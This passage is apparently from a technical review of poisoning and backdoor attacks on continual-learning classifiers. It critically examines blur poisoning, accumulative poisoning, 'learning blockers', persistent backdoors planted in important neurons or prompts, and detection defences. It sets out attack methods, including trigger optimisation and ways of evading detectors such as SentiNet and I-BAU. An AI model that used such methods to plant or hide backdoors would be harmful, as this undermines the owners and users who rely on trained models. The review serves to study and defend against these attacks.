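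The claim that poisoning one task disrupts the whole sequence therefore rests mainly on the results for LwF. Learning without memorizing (LwM), a related method, gave nearly the same results. Blurred images harmed both methods more than they harmed EWC, possibly because LwF and LwM rely on the new task's images to preserve old knowledge and EWC does not. However, EWC also had less old knowledge to lose.

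### How much of the task the attacker must corrupt

Pawlak and colleagues found that the attack did substantial damage only when the attacker corrupted about 90% or more of the images in the affected classes. Below that share, even the most severe corruption had little effect. This makes sense if the network is learning a shortcut, because a modest number of sharp deer images would be enough for it to learn that sharpness doesn't always indicate a dog.

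A supplier of all the images in a class could meet this condition, but a supplier of a tenth of them could not. The attacker also can't cause slight damage by corrupting a small share of the images. Adjusting the severity of the corruption gives finer control, and the mildest level harms only the poisoned task, and only slightly.

Using several corruptions doesn't help the attacker either. When Pawlak and colleagues divided five corruptions among the ten classes of a CIFAR-100 task, LwF lost about 3 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, compared with about 13 when they used one corruption. Accuracy on the poisoned task fell further with five corruptions (from 61.7% to 28.7%) than with one (to 45.5%), presumably because each of the five identified particular classes.

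#### Stored examples

Replay protects the other tasks from this attack. When a simple replay learner on CIFAR-10 had a memory of 2,000 images, the bait attack changed its accuracy from 73.9% to 73.8% on earlier tasks and from 86.4% to 86.9% on later ones. The stored images are sharp and come from many classes, so sharpness no longer identifies any one class.

Replay does not protect the poisoned task itself. Under the uniform attack, the replay learner's accuracy on that task fell from 74.8% to zero, and its overall accuracy fell by 14.5 points, far more than LwF's. With clean exemplars in memory, the learner behaves much like a static classifier, so the damage is contained but the blurred classes are misclassified.

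Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up makes replay look better than it would in practice. Because the attacker can poison only one task, every image already in memory is guaranteed to be clean. A real owner has no such guarantee, and Perla and colleagues did moderate damage to some replay learners by poisoning the exemplars.

#### The strength of regularisation

A stronger penalty moves some of the harm from later tasks to earlier ones. Pawlak and colleagues varied the strength of LwF's penalty, $\lambda$, under the bait attack on CIFAR-100. At $\lambda=1$, earlier tasks lost 3.1 points and later tasks lost 12.6. At $\lambda=10$, they lost 7.1 and 7.4 points, respectively.

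They reason that a less plastic learner absorbs less poison, which is certainly true of a frozen one. That reasoning doesn't explain why the loss on earlier tasks more than doubled. A learner with a weak penalty has already forgotten much of what it learned on earlier tasks, so the attack may have less left to damage.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite for reliance on colour. Greater stability carried more of it forward to later tasks, and greater plasticity carried more of it back to earlier ones. The two results can both be right because one is about accuracy and the other is about how a model reaches its answers. Adjusting the balance between stability and plasticity did not protect both earlier and later tasks in either case.

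In a CIFAR-10 test, the bait attack did by far the most lasting harm when it poisoned the first task, and the learner then struggled with every later task. Pawlak and colleagues consider poisoning the first task less of a threat in practice, because the model's owner usually has the most control over the first dataset or can start with a trusted model.

### Why validation data hide the damage

An owner usually checks a new model on validation images held back from training. In continual learning, those images typically come from the same delivery as the training images, so the attacker has corrupted them too. A model that separates deer from dogs by blur will therefore score well on the validation images and appear to have learned the task.

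With clean data, accuracy was almost the same on the validation images and on separate test images. Under attack, validation accuracy still looked reasonable while test accuracy fell. Just after LwF trained on the CIFAR-100 task, its accuracy on clean test images of that task was 78.9% without poison, 64.4% with the uniform attack and 52.2% with the bait attack. The owner has no clean test images, so can't see this gap, and can't know in advance what accuracy to expect on unfamiliar classes.

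A small set of trustworthy images of the new classes, from a different source, would expose the problem. Opening some of the files would also expose it, at least for the more severe corruptions. Automatic filters are less likely to help, since most are designed for datasets in which only a small share of the data is bad.

### The rollback defence

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that checks the model after each task. The owner saves the weights before training on a task and afterwards measures how much the network has changed. If the change is suspiciously large, the owner restores the saved weights and moves on to the next task.

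To measure the change, the owner runs the task's images through the network before and after training and computes the average activations (the signals inside the network) at each layer. Let $\bar a_l$ be the average at layer $l$, and let $L$ be the number of layers. The change at one layer is

$$v_l=\big\lVert \bar a_l^{\text{after}}-\bar a_l^{\text{before}}\big\rVert_2 .$$

The method adds up these changes from the first layer to the last and draws a line between the two ends of the resulting curve. If the layers are one unit apart, the line's angle is

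$$\beta=\arctan\left(\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}v_l\right).$$

A larger average change per layer gives a larger angle, so the angle adds no information beyond that average. Pawlak and colleagues call this a test on task vectors, a term that usually means differences between weights, but their algorithm compares activations. The owner sets the threshold by training several times on an early task assumed to be clean, using different random seeds, and taking the largest angle. The owner then treats any later task with a larger angle as poisoned.

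#### How often an alarm is right

On CIFAR-100 tasks, the test caught 80% of uniform attacks, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%, and 60% of bait attacks, with an overall accuracy of 86.2%. Pawlak and colleagues write that 8% of the test tasks were poisoned. At that rate, calling every task clean would be 92% accurate, and the reported accuracies would imply that only 51% of the alarms for uniform attacks and 31% of those for bait attacks were correct.

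The 8% figure can't be correct for these results, though. Pawlak and colleagues also report that 97.8% of clean tasks passed the test, so with 8% of tasks poisoned, overall accuracy would have been about 96% for uniform attacks and 95% for bait attacks. All the reported figures fit a set of 65 tasks, 20 of them poisoned, in which the test passed 44 of the 45 clean tasks and caught 16 uniform attacks or 12 bait attacks. Labelling every task clean would be only 69% accurate on this set. Of the tasks the test flagged as poisoned, 16 of 17 were poisoned for uniform attacks and 12 of 13 for bait attacks.

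So the detector is better than the stated mix suggests, but an owner would probably face far fewer poisoned tasks than 20 in 65. If the detection rates stay the same, the share of correct alarms depends on how common poisoning is:

| Share of tasks poisoned | Correct alarms, uniform attack | Correct alarms, bait attack |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (the apparent test set) | 94% | 92% |
| 8% | 76% | 70% |
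| 1% | 27% | 21% |

These estimates are uncertain because they rest on a single false alarm in 45 clean tasks. A 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate reaches about 12%. At that rate, with 8% of tasks poisoned, only 37% of alarms would be correct for uniform attacks and 31% for bait attacks.

When Pawlak and colleagues lowered the threshold from the maximum of the clean angles to the 75th percentile, the detection rate rose to 95% for uniform attacks and 80% for bait attacks, but the test also flagged a fifth of the clean tasks. The 90th percentile did best overall, catching 85% of uniform attacks and 70% of bait attacks with still only one false alarm. They picked it by comparing five thresholds on the same test tasks, so its advantage may not carry over to new data.

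In class-incremental learning, a false alarm makes the model skip a task, so it never learns the classes in that task. A correct alarm also leaves the classes unlearned until the owner finds clean images of them, so a malicious supplier can keep the model from learning them even without being able to damage it.

The evaluation was also narrow. All the poisoned tasks came fourth in the sequence, and every task in the test had ten classes, as did the one used to set the threshold. A clean task with more classes or unfamiliar images might also change the network enough to be flagged as poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and chose a corruption to stay below the threshold, and they offer no guarantee like the one Hu and Duan prove for their own defence, task-to-task verification.

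An owner could try to remove the false cue instead of skipping a suspicious task. Lee and colleagues store a balanced set of images with and without the cue in each class, then retrain only the network's last layer on that set. In a class-incremental test on ImageNet classes, where the cue was added noise, this lowered iCaRL's rate of changed answers from 34.6% to 12.9% and raised its accuracy from 36.8% to 41.8%. The method requires the owner to know the cue and to have examples of each class without it, but an attacker who blurs every image in a class leaves no such examples.

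## Poisoning one update to spoil a later one

When Pawlak and colleagues blurred one task's images, performance on later tasks fell as part of a general decline. Some attackers deliberately poison one update so that the damage appears at a later one, when the owner may already have tested and accepted the poisoned model. An attack from 2021 prepares a model to collapse when it trains on a particular batch. A 2026 paper describes an attack designed to stop a model from learning a class it has not yet seen.

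### Preparing a model to fail

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) attacks online learning, in which a model trains on small batches of data as they arrive. The classes stay the same throughout. The owner monitors accuracy and stops training if it falls, so an attack that did a little damage with every batch would be stopped before it did much harm. The paper's attacker first uses many batches to change the weights without much effect on accuracy (the accumulative phase). The model then trains on one more batch, the trigger batch, and its accuracy drops in a single step.

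The attack is based on what one training step does to the loss on clean validation data $V$. If the model has weights $\theta_T$ and trains on batch $S_T$ with learning rate $\beta$, then approximately

$$L(V,\theta_{T+1})\approx L(V,\theta_T)-\beta\,J(\theta_T),\qquad J(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(V,\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S_T,\theta).$$

$J$ is normally positive, because a step that improves the model on one batch also improves it on similar images. If $J$ is negative, the step makes the model worse. An ordinary attacker tries to make it negative by altering $S_T$. But $J$ also depends on the weights, which the attacker can influence through earlier batches. At each earlier step $t$, the attacker therefore perturbs the images in batch $S_t$ to solve

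$$\max_{\delta_t}\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S_t+\delta_t,\theta_t)^{\top}\Big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S_t,\theta_t)+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets keeps the poisoned gradient close to the clean one, so the model keeps learning and stays accurate. The second moves the weights towards values at which $J$ is lower, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker finds the perturbations with PGD.

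The attacker needs the current weights at every step and must see each batch before the model trains on it. Because $J$ contains the trigger batch, the attacker must also know that batch from the beginning. This is easy if the attacker will supply the batch, but not if it will be someone else's clean data.

The trigger here also differs from a backdoor trigger in that it is a batch of training data, which the attacker may not need to alter, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary test images.

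#### Altered images do less damage than altered gradients

In Pang and colleagues' most striking result, a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.1% to 27.7% after one step on a clean trigger batch. However, the attacker altered gradients, not images. The experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices each compute an update from their own data and send only that update to a central server. Each of the 100 images in a batch stood for one device. An attacker who controlled a single device could choose its gradient to cancel out the other 99 and determine the direction of the whole update, so the 1% poisoning rate is a poor measure of the attacker's influence.

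The damage was much smaller when the attacker could only perturb images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in the trigger step on CIFAR-10 when the attacker altered every image in each batch.

| Largest change per pixel | Poisoned trigger alone | After an accumulative phase | Also updating the trigger during that phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
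| 16/255 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |

The preparation clearly helps the attacker, but a loss of 11 points is far from collapse. Pang and colleagues increased it slightly, to 12 points, by raising the momentum of the victim's training algorithm from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase, but an attacker who only supplies data can't change that setting. In a separate test, altering 10% of each batch still caused a drop of 6.2 points, compared with 12.0 when the attacker altered the whole batch.

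Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, re-ran the attack with perturbed images and got a larger drop of 25.3 points on CIFAR-10. But the preparation was no longer hidden, because a single poisoned batch had already lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 75.7% before the trigger. On CIFAR-100, the preparation lowered accuracy by 16.1 points and the trigger by only 10.3. Zhao and colleagues describe the accumulative phase as causing no immediate loss of accuracy. That is roughly true of the runs by Pang and colleagues, who stopped the phase if accuracy fell below about 80%, but not of the runs by Zhu, Guo and colleagues. An owner who tested the model after every batch would have had a warning, but only one batch in which to act on it.

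#### Comparing the model with its past self

In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, reduced the trigger's effect from 25.3 points to 4.6. Their own defence reduced it to 3.8. It compares the current model's output for each new image with that of an older saved copy. The attacker designs the poison for the current weights, so the outputs tend to differ more for poisoned images than for clean ones. The defence then perturbs suspicious images to lower their loss before the model trains on them.

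The signal depends on how old the saved copy is. With one network, VGG-11, poison images usually produced no more disagreement than clean ones until the copy was at least 28 epochs old (an epoch is one pass through the training data). An attacker who knows about the check can try to keep the disagreement small, but this weakens the attack. In one test, doing so cut the drop at the trigger from 30.0 points to 5.4.

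Neither defence restored the model to its starting accuracy of 86.3%. It finished at 75.1% with clipping and 77.3% with Zhu and colleagues' method, and most of the loss came before the trigger arrived.

Pang and colleagues' model trains on the trigger batch right after the preparation. If it trained on clean data in between, the preparation might wear off. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a federated experiment on CIFAR-10 in which attackers poisoned the first 120 rounds of training and then left. Clean training up to round 200 corrected the damage because it covered the same classes. In class-incremental learning, the later data belong to other classes, so there is less reason to expect a repair.

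### Blocking a class before it arrives

Kluss and Bunzel attack class-incremental learners with poisoned data they call "learning blockers", which is meant to keep the model from learning a particular class. Their example is a system that learns to detect new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker who manipulates one update could stop the system from learning a type introduced in the next.

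Kluss and Bunzel add an attempt to choose which future class suffers from the poisoning. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before, but this overlooks Pawlak and colleagues, who had already measured the harm that a poisoned task does to later ones and had similarly claimed to be first in July 2025.

Their attacker controls the data of one task and knows at least one label from another. They suggest the attacker could be a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server or a contractor who trains the model. Four of the six attacks also require access to the model and the learning method. An attacker without access might build a copy of the model from its outputs, but in the experiments they give the attacker the copy.

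#### Exchanging labels or images

Two of the attacks need no access to the model. Suppose the learner trains on handwritten twos in one task and nines in a later one. In the label-exchange attack, the attacker labels all the twos as nines, so the learner already associates the label 9 with twos when it trains on the real nines. In the full-tensor-exchange attack, the attacker replaces all the images of twos with images of nines but keeps the label 2. The learner then has to unlearn that association when it trains on nines labeled 9.

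To exchange labels, the attacker only has to know that a class called 9 is coming. Exchanging the images also requires having the future images.

#### Pulling classes together or pushing them apart

The other four attacks perturb images with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker trains a copy of the model and changes each image step by step according to the copy's loss for $y'$, the label of the other task.

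In an attraction attack, the attacker keeps the version of the image with the lowest loss for $y'$. This should pull the two classes together in feature space and make them hard to tell apart. In a repulsion attack, the attacker keeps the version with the highest loss, to push the classes apart. Kluss and Bunzel reason that the model would then have to change its weights a lot to learn the images, and that its protection against forgetting would resist such a change.

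As printed, though, both kinds of attack use the same step, which lowers the loss for $y'$. If the code does the same, a repulsion attack searches in the direction opposite to its goal and keeps the least successful result, so it may do little more than add noise.

Each attack also comes in two versions. In the preceding version, the attacker perturbs an earlier task's data to spoil a later task whose own data stay clean. The attacker first trains the copy on both tasks, and so needs the later task's images in advance. In the coincident version, the attacker perturbs the data of the task it wants the learner to fail, and an earlier clean task only supplies the label $y'$.

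Kluss and Bunzel say that a person would find the perturbations hard to see, but the limit is fairly loose. They allow a Euclidean distance of 6 from the original. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 0.11 per value, more than three times the 8/255 allowed in the static benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. (If the limit applies to images after rescaling, the visible change would be smaller.)

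#### The experiments

Every dataset has ten tasks of one class each, always in the same order. On MNIST, Kluss and Bunzel tested only the two exchange attacks and only against iCaRL, but they covered nearly every pair of an earlier and a later task. On CIFAR-10, they tested all six attacks against iCaRL, DER and ER-ACE, but only on pairs of consecutive tasks. ER-ACE is a replay learner that computes the loss separately on stored and new examples so that the new class does not dominate.

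Kluss and Bunzel report 4,480 runs, although the rows of their table add up to 4,500. Half of these are clean runs for comparison. The runs cover less than the total suggests, because most are repeats. On CIFAR-10, they tested each attack against each learner on only eight pairs of classes. Because the order is fixed, a given pair of positions also always involves the same two classes, so the experiments can't separate the effect of timing from that of how similar the classes look. They acknowledge that they did not have time to vary the order.

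On MNIST, label exchange lowered accuracy on the later class for every pair, by up to 62 percentage points. The number of tasks in between made no clear difference, possibly because iCaRL stores the mislabelled twos as exemplars. The prototype for 9 would then lie between the twos and the nines, and later clean tasks would not correct it.

Exchanging the images lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 60 points on MNIST. The drop was largest when the poisoned task came first and the victim last, and small when the two were close together. Kluss and Bunzel conclude that early poisoning works best. However, only one pair of tasks is nine apart, and it always uses the digits zero and nine.

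The table shows what happened to the later class on CIFAR-10. In the last two rows, this is the task that the attacker perturbed.

| Attack | Data altered | Accuracy on the later class |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Earlier task | Fell by up to 40% for DER; fell strongly for ER-ACE and iCaRL, except on one class |
| Full-tensor exchange | Earlier task | Rose once for DER and otherwise hardly changed; fell in some cases for ER-ACE and iCaRL |
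| Attraction, preceding | Earlier task | No change for DER; slightly lower in five of eight pairs for ER-ACE, but over 20% higher in one; higher in five of eight for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, preceding | Earlier task | Lower in four of eight pairs for DER and much higher in one; mostly unchanged for ER-ACE; two clear rises and one clear fall for iCaRL |
| Attraction, coincident | The later task itself | Near zero |
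| Repulsion, coincident | The later task itself | Near zero, with one exception |

### How much harm reaches the future class

The near-zero accuracies come from poisoning a class's own training data, which is also possible with a static classifier. They are also puzzling, because the attacker perturbed, on average, fewer than half of the images in the task, so the learner still had more than 2,600 clean, correctly labelled images of the class. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, corrupting such a small share of a class had little effect. PGD perturbations may be more harmful than blur, but Kluss and Bunzel do not explain why so many clean images did not help.

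When the attacker perturbed only the earlier task, the effect on the later one was weak and inconsistent. Kluss and Bunzel reported that repulsion reduced accuracy on the later task by no more than 10%, and some of the increases in accuracy were larger than that. Neither attack reliably blocked the next class. Both did much more damage to the class whose images the attacker had altered, which lost up to 70% of its accuracy under repulsion. This weakens the argument that learning blockers are hard to notice at the time, because an owner with a few clean test images of the current class would see the damage straight away.

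The forgetting results are also hard to interpret. Exchanging the images increased forgetting by up to about 25% on CIFAR-10, but Kluss and Bunzel measured this on the poisoned class, for which the learner had seen only another class's images. The increase therefore gives little evidence of whether the attack makes the learner forget older classes it had learned properly.

That leaves label exchange as the clearest evidence that an attacker can spoil a class in advance. Kluss and Bunzel do not train a static classifier on the same data, but one should still recognise nines and fail only on twos, because if all the twos and nines carry the label 9, nothing in the data contradicts the label on the nines. If so, a loss of up to 62 points on the nines would be due to learning in sequence.

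The image exchange is less convincing for the same reason. If half the images of nines are labelled 2 and half are labelled 9, a static classifier can do little better than guess between the two labels. It would lose about 50 points on the nines, not much less than the 60 that iCaRL lost in the worst case.

Label exchange is crude, however. The attacker has to relabel an entire task and know the name of a class that has not yet arrived. Kluss and Bunzel suggest testing whether changing a smaller share of the data would work, but have not done so. The attack is also easy to detect, because the expected class is missing from the delivery and a future one appears early. An owner who compares the labels in each delivery with the classes due in that update would catch it before training begins.

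## Backdoors that must survive later updates

The attacks in the last section need a later update to do their damage, but later updates can erase a backdoor. The attacker plants the trigger during one task but may want to use it only after the model has trained on several others. If those tasks contain no triggered images, their loss doesn't measure whether the model still responds to the trigger, and training may change the weights that the response depends on.

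*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) examined models that their owners periodically fine-tune (train further) on new data. It found that enough fine-tuning removes backdoors from these models, and that more updates and larger learning rates speed up the removal. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning failed to remove backdoors from static models.

Methods that reduce forgetting in continual learning can also help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) treats the removal of a backdoor by fine-tuning as a case of catastrophic forgetting. An attacker who controls training first plants the backdoor, then trains the model on a second task to move the weights to a region where fine-tuning affects the backdoor less. The attacker looks for a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly change the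 loss.

A continual learner's own protection against forgetting might also preserve a backdoor, but the effect depends on the method. EWC's importance $F_i$ is an average over the old task's examples. If a share $q$ of those examples carries the trigger, the average splits into two parts:

$$F_i=(1-q)\,F_i^{\text{clean}}+q\,F_i^{\text{trig}}.$$

When $q$ is 1%, EWC gives a weight that matters only to the trigger a hundredth of the importance it would get if every image carried the trigger. EWC should therefore only weakly protect a backdoor that relies on such weights. Protection should be much stronger if the trigger relies on the same weights as the clean classes. LwF's penalty uses only the new task's images, so if those are clean, it does nothing directly to preserve the backdoor. Replay can preserve the backdoor if triggered images enter the memory.

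### False memories in a continual learner

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, argued that EWC would retain a backdoor because it is designed to prevent forgetting. They trained a small network on permuted MNIST and split MNIST, each with five tasks. The attacker put a 3×3-pixel grey square in the corner of 1% of a task's training images and gave those images a wrong label. The attacker needed no access to the model.

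The first task was always clean. At test time, the attacker added the square to images from that task to make the model misclassify digits it had learned correctly. The researchers poisoned the last four tasks, the last two, or only the last one. They report accuracy on mixtures of images with and without the square. When half the images carry the square, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves, which gives the last column of the table.

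| Dataset | Poisoned tasks | First task, no square | First task, half with square | Implied accuracy with square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Last four | 98.0% | 68.6% | 39% |
| Permuted MNIST | Last two | 98.0% | 90.4% | 83% |
| Permuted MNIST | Last one | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85% |
| Split-MNIST | Last four | 98.6% | 76.1% | 54% |
| Split-MNIST | Last two | 98.3% | 76.0% | 54% |
| Split-MNIST | Last one | 96.4% | 75.1% | 54% |

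On permuted MNIST, poisoning one task had a modest effect, since the model still classified 85% of the tagged digits correctly. On Split-MNIST, the attack was close to its maximum strength. The first task contains only zeros and ones, so a model that labeled every tagged image a zero would still be right about half the time.

Umer and colleagues found that poisoning only the last Split-MNIST task did slightly more harm than poisoning four tasks. They suggest that the network learns a trigger more strongly when it is paired with fewer false labels. The last column doesn't support this, because accuracy on tagged images was the same in all three cases and the extra harm came from untagged images.

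"Forgetting" is a misleading name for the effect, since the model classified first-task images without the square about as well as before. The experiments also don't test whether the backdoor persists, because in every version the attacker poisoned the final task and no clean update followed. The claim that the model will not forget the misinformation over time was therefore a prediction.

*Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* later extended the attack to more learners. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) used triggers too faint for a person to see and added the SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets. They report that poisoning 1% of a single task can be enough for the attack to work, even if that task is unrelated to the target. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental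 Learners* (2023) tested 11 learners in three continual-learning settings against an attacker with no details of the model. It reports that poisoning data at any point can ruin performance on earlier or later tasks.

### Hiding a backdoor in stable weights

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, measured how well backdoors survive later updates. They began with three existing backdoors, which they planted in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. BadNets uses a fixed pattern, a dynamic backdoor varies the pattern from image to image, and a clean-label attack called Narcissus uses a faint pattern.

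Heat maps showed which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer. For a picture of a dog with a trigger in the corner, the most influential part was at first the trigger and later the dog's face. In a learner with generative replay, the answer changed from the attacker's "cat" back to "dog" at the second task for the clean-label attack, the third for BadNets and the fourth for the dynamic backdoor.

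Existing backdoors weakened with LwF but did not fail completely, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that they are ineffective in continual learning is too strong. Over the five tasks, the three attacks made the model assign triggered images to the attacker's class at average rates of 73% to 75%. These averages include the first task, when the backdoor was new, and success fell significantly later.

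#### What the two attackers control

In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss, for example in a public repository that the owner copies from. The attacker never sees the training data or settings. During training, the code adds the trigger to some images $x$ to make $x^+$, replaces their labels $y$ with the attacker's label $y^+$, and calculates

$$\ell_{\text{blind}}=L(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\,L(\theta;x^+,y^+).$$

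The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the second teaches it the backdoor. A constraint limits the rise in the combined loss for each earlier task to 5% in the experiments. Checking that constraint requires data from the earlier tasks, which many continual learners no longer have.

The altered code runs during every task to preserve the old backdoor, so the later updates are not clean. A high success rate at the end is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor can survive on its own.

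The Latent Task Backdoor is a better test, because its attacker controls the training of only one task and all later training is clean. Such an attacker might publish a trained model that others then update. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker uses the diagonal of the Fisher information, the same quantity as EWC's $F_i$, to find the neurons that matter most to the task, roughly the top 2%.
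2. The attacker selects 70% of these neurons if the victim uses regularisation, or 90% if it uses replay, since weights change more under replay.
3. The attacker adds a fixed amount to the selected neurons' weights and trains the model on triggered images, with a loss that also penalises poor performance on clean ones:

$$\ell_{\text{latent}}=L(\theta;x^+,y^+)+\max\big(0,\;L(\theta;x,y)-\varepsilon\big).$$

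The method depends on important neurons changing little during later tasks. The researchers checked this with A-GEM, a learner that uses stored examples to keep updates from raising the loss on old tasks. Over five CIFAR-10 tasks, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen neurons. The sets of neurons that any two tasks relied on also overlapped by at most 6.4%.

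A further experiment supports this explanation. It compared backdoors planted in important neurons with backdoors planted in random ones, across 20 random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when it was in random ones.

Someone who can only supply data cannot carry out either attack, because one requires changing the owner's code and the other requires changing the model's weights directly.

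#### How success changed over later tasks

The tests covered EWC, SI, LwF, A-GEM, deep generative replay and context-dependent gating, which switches on a different set of neurons for each task. Across these six methods, two networks and three image datasets, the latent attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average and 82% in the worst case. The blind attack did about as well. The table gives the latent attack's results in the tests that tracked it task by task, including one on newsgroup posts.

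| Learner and data | Number of tasks | Success rate | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Split-MNIST | 5 | 89–99% | Under 2% per task |
| EWC, permuted MNIST | 10 | 81–97% | Under 1.4% per task |
| A-GEM, Split-MNIST | 5 | 94–98% | Under 0.8% per task |
| A-GEM, permuted MNIST | 10 | 89–93% | About 0.8% per task |
| Context-dependent gating, newsgroup posts | 10 | 93.4% on average | Lowest in the last task, at 85% |

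In the newsgroup test, the attacker's trigger was a baseball player's name. Adding it to a post about hockey made the model classify the post as baseball.

The backdoor lasts longer than the older ones, but it still fades. A loss of 1.4 points per task would add up to nearly 13 points after nine more tasks, and a system in use might go through hundreds of updates.

Generative replay did not remove the backdoor either. This is consistent with Kang, Shi and Zhang's finding that generators easily reproduced fixed patterns in the images they imitated. The learner may therefore rehearse the trigger along with the old classes.

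The latent attack sometimes lowered accuracy enough for the model's owner to notice. With the smaller network on Split-MNIST, five of the six learners had at least 99% accuracy without an attack and 91% to 93% with one.

#### Tests against existing detectors

Guo and colleagues tried two defences designed for static models on an LwF learner. SentiNet finds the region of an image that most influences the answer and checks whether pasting it onto other images gives them the same label. I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that could activate a backdoor, then adjusts the model to resist them. The latent attack's success rate fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU.

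However, the researchers modified the attack separately for each defence. For SentiNet, they added a loss term that made the important region of a triggered image resemble that of a clean one. For I-BAU, they trained the model to resist the kind of change the defence looks for. The results show that an attacker who knows which defence the owner uses can evade it. They don't show how well either defence works against the unmodified attack, or whether one version of the attack could evade both.

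An attacker who publishes a pre-trained model may not know what others will train it on. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues address this case for class-incremental learning in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*. They point out that earlier backdoor attacks on pre-trained models become less effective when the attacker knows neither the later tasks nor their data.

### Learners that train only prompts

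Some newer continual learners freeze a large pretrained image model and learn a set of prompts, small vectors that the model processes along with the image. In learning to prompt (L2P), each prompt has a key vector. The frozen model computes a feature vector for the image, and the learner uses the prompts whose keys are most similar to that feature vector. This works well without storing old images, which suits a model owner who gets private data from several suppliers.

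*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) assumes that one of these suppliers is malicious. The attacker supplies the images for one class, $c$, with correct labels, and has no access to the model or to other suppliers' data. The attacker adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to at most 25 of these images, and later adds the same pattern to an image of any other class to make the model classify it as $c$. This attacker has far less access than the two that Guo and colleagues describe.

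To design the pattern, the attacker trains a substitute learner and minimises its loss for class $c$ on the attacker's own images $D_c$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 16/255}\;\sum_{x\in D_c}L\big(f(x+\delta;P),\,c\big).$$

Here $f$ is the frozen model and $P$ the substitute's prompts. Nguyen and colleagues identify three obstacles.

The pattern has to work on images the attacker has never seen. The attacker therefore trains the substitute partly on a public dataset, such as Tiny-ImageNet, and relies on how the learner selects prompts. If the pattern makes the learner select a particular prompt, that prompt can lead it to the wrong class whatever the image contains. In one test, triggered images were most similar to the key of a prompt that clean images matched least.

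The pattern also has to keep working as the victim learns new classes. To simulate this learning, the attacker splits the public dataset in two and designs a first version of the pattern on a substitute trained with one half. The attacker then trains the substitute's prompts on the other half, adjusts the pattern to suit the changed prompts, and repeats these two steps for five or ten rounds.

Finally, the pattern can turn into adversarial noise, which fools even a model that has never trained on any poison. The attack would then be a form of evasion, and the owner could use defences against adversarial examples. In tests on clean models, images with patterns designed using the usual softmax loss, in which the classes compete for probability, fooled the models 34% to 97% of the time, and at 97% the poisoning contributes almost nothing to the attack.

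The solution is a binary loss that treats the score for class $c$ separately from the other classes, so optimization is less likely to raise that score far above the rest. In the four tests, patterns designed this way never made a clean model predict the attacker's class, so when they succeed on a poisoned model, the poison is responsible.

#### Success over 5, 10 and 20 tasks

The main experiments use ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes and includes drawings and other unusual renderings of objects. The attacker's class is in the first task. The table gives the attack's success rate at the end of training for four of the six learners.

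| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by at most about one point. The L2P results probably overstate slightly how effective the attack is, because the substitute learner uses the same settings as L2P. HiDe-Prompt is a stricter test because its frozen model has different pre-training, and the attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time.

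CODA-Prompt resisted the backdoor best over 20 tasks. It uses a weighted mixture of all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so prompts learned from clean tasks still influence its answer to a triggered image. The backdoor lasts longest in learners that keep prompts separate, which seems analogous to hiding a backdoor in neurons that later tasks don't use.

Narcissus, the clean-label attack that the new attack builds on, lost effectiveness much faster. On the bird dataset CUB-200, it ended with success rates between 10% and 58%, while the new attack stayed above 99.9%. The new attack differs from Narcissus in both its loss function and its simulated updates, so this comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Running more rounds of simulated updates did not consistently help.

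The attacker also makes the pattern three times stronger at test time than in the training images. Each pixel can then change by up to 48/255, which makes the pattern much easier to see than the poison.

### Defences for learners that update

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) proposes a defence that exploits the faintness of the attacker's trigger. During training, the defender teaches the model a random, clearly visible pattern, which should overpower the faint one so that the model classifies even triggered images correctly. The defender doesn't have to know which images are poisoned, which task and class the attacker is targeting, or the trigger's shape, size or position.

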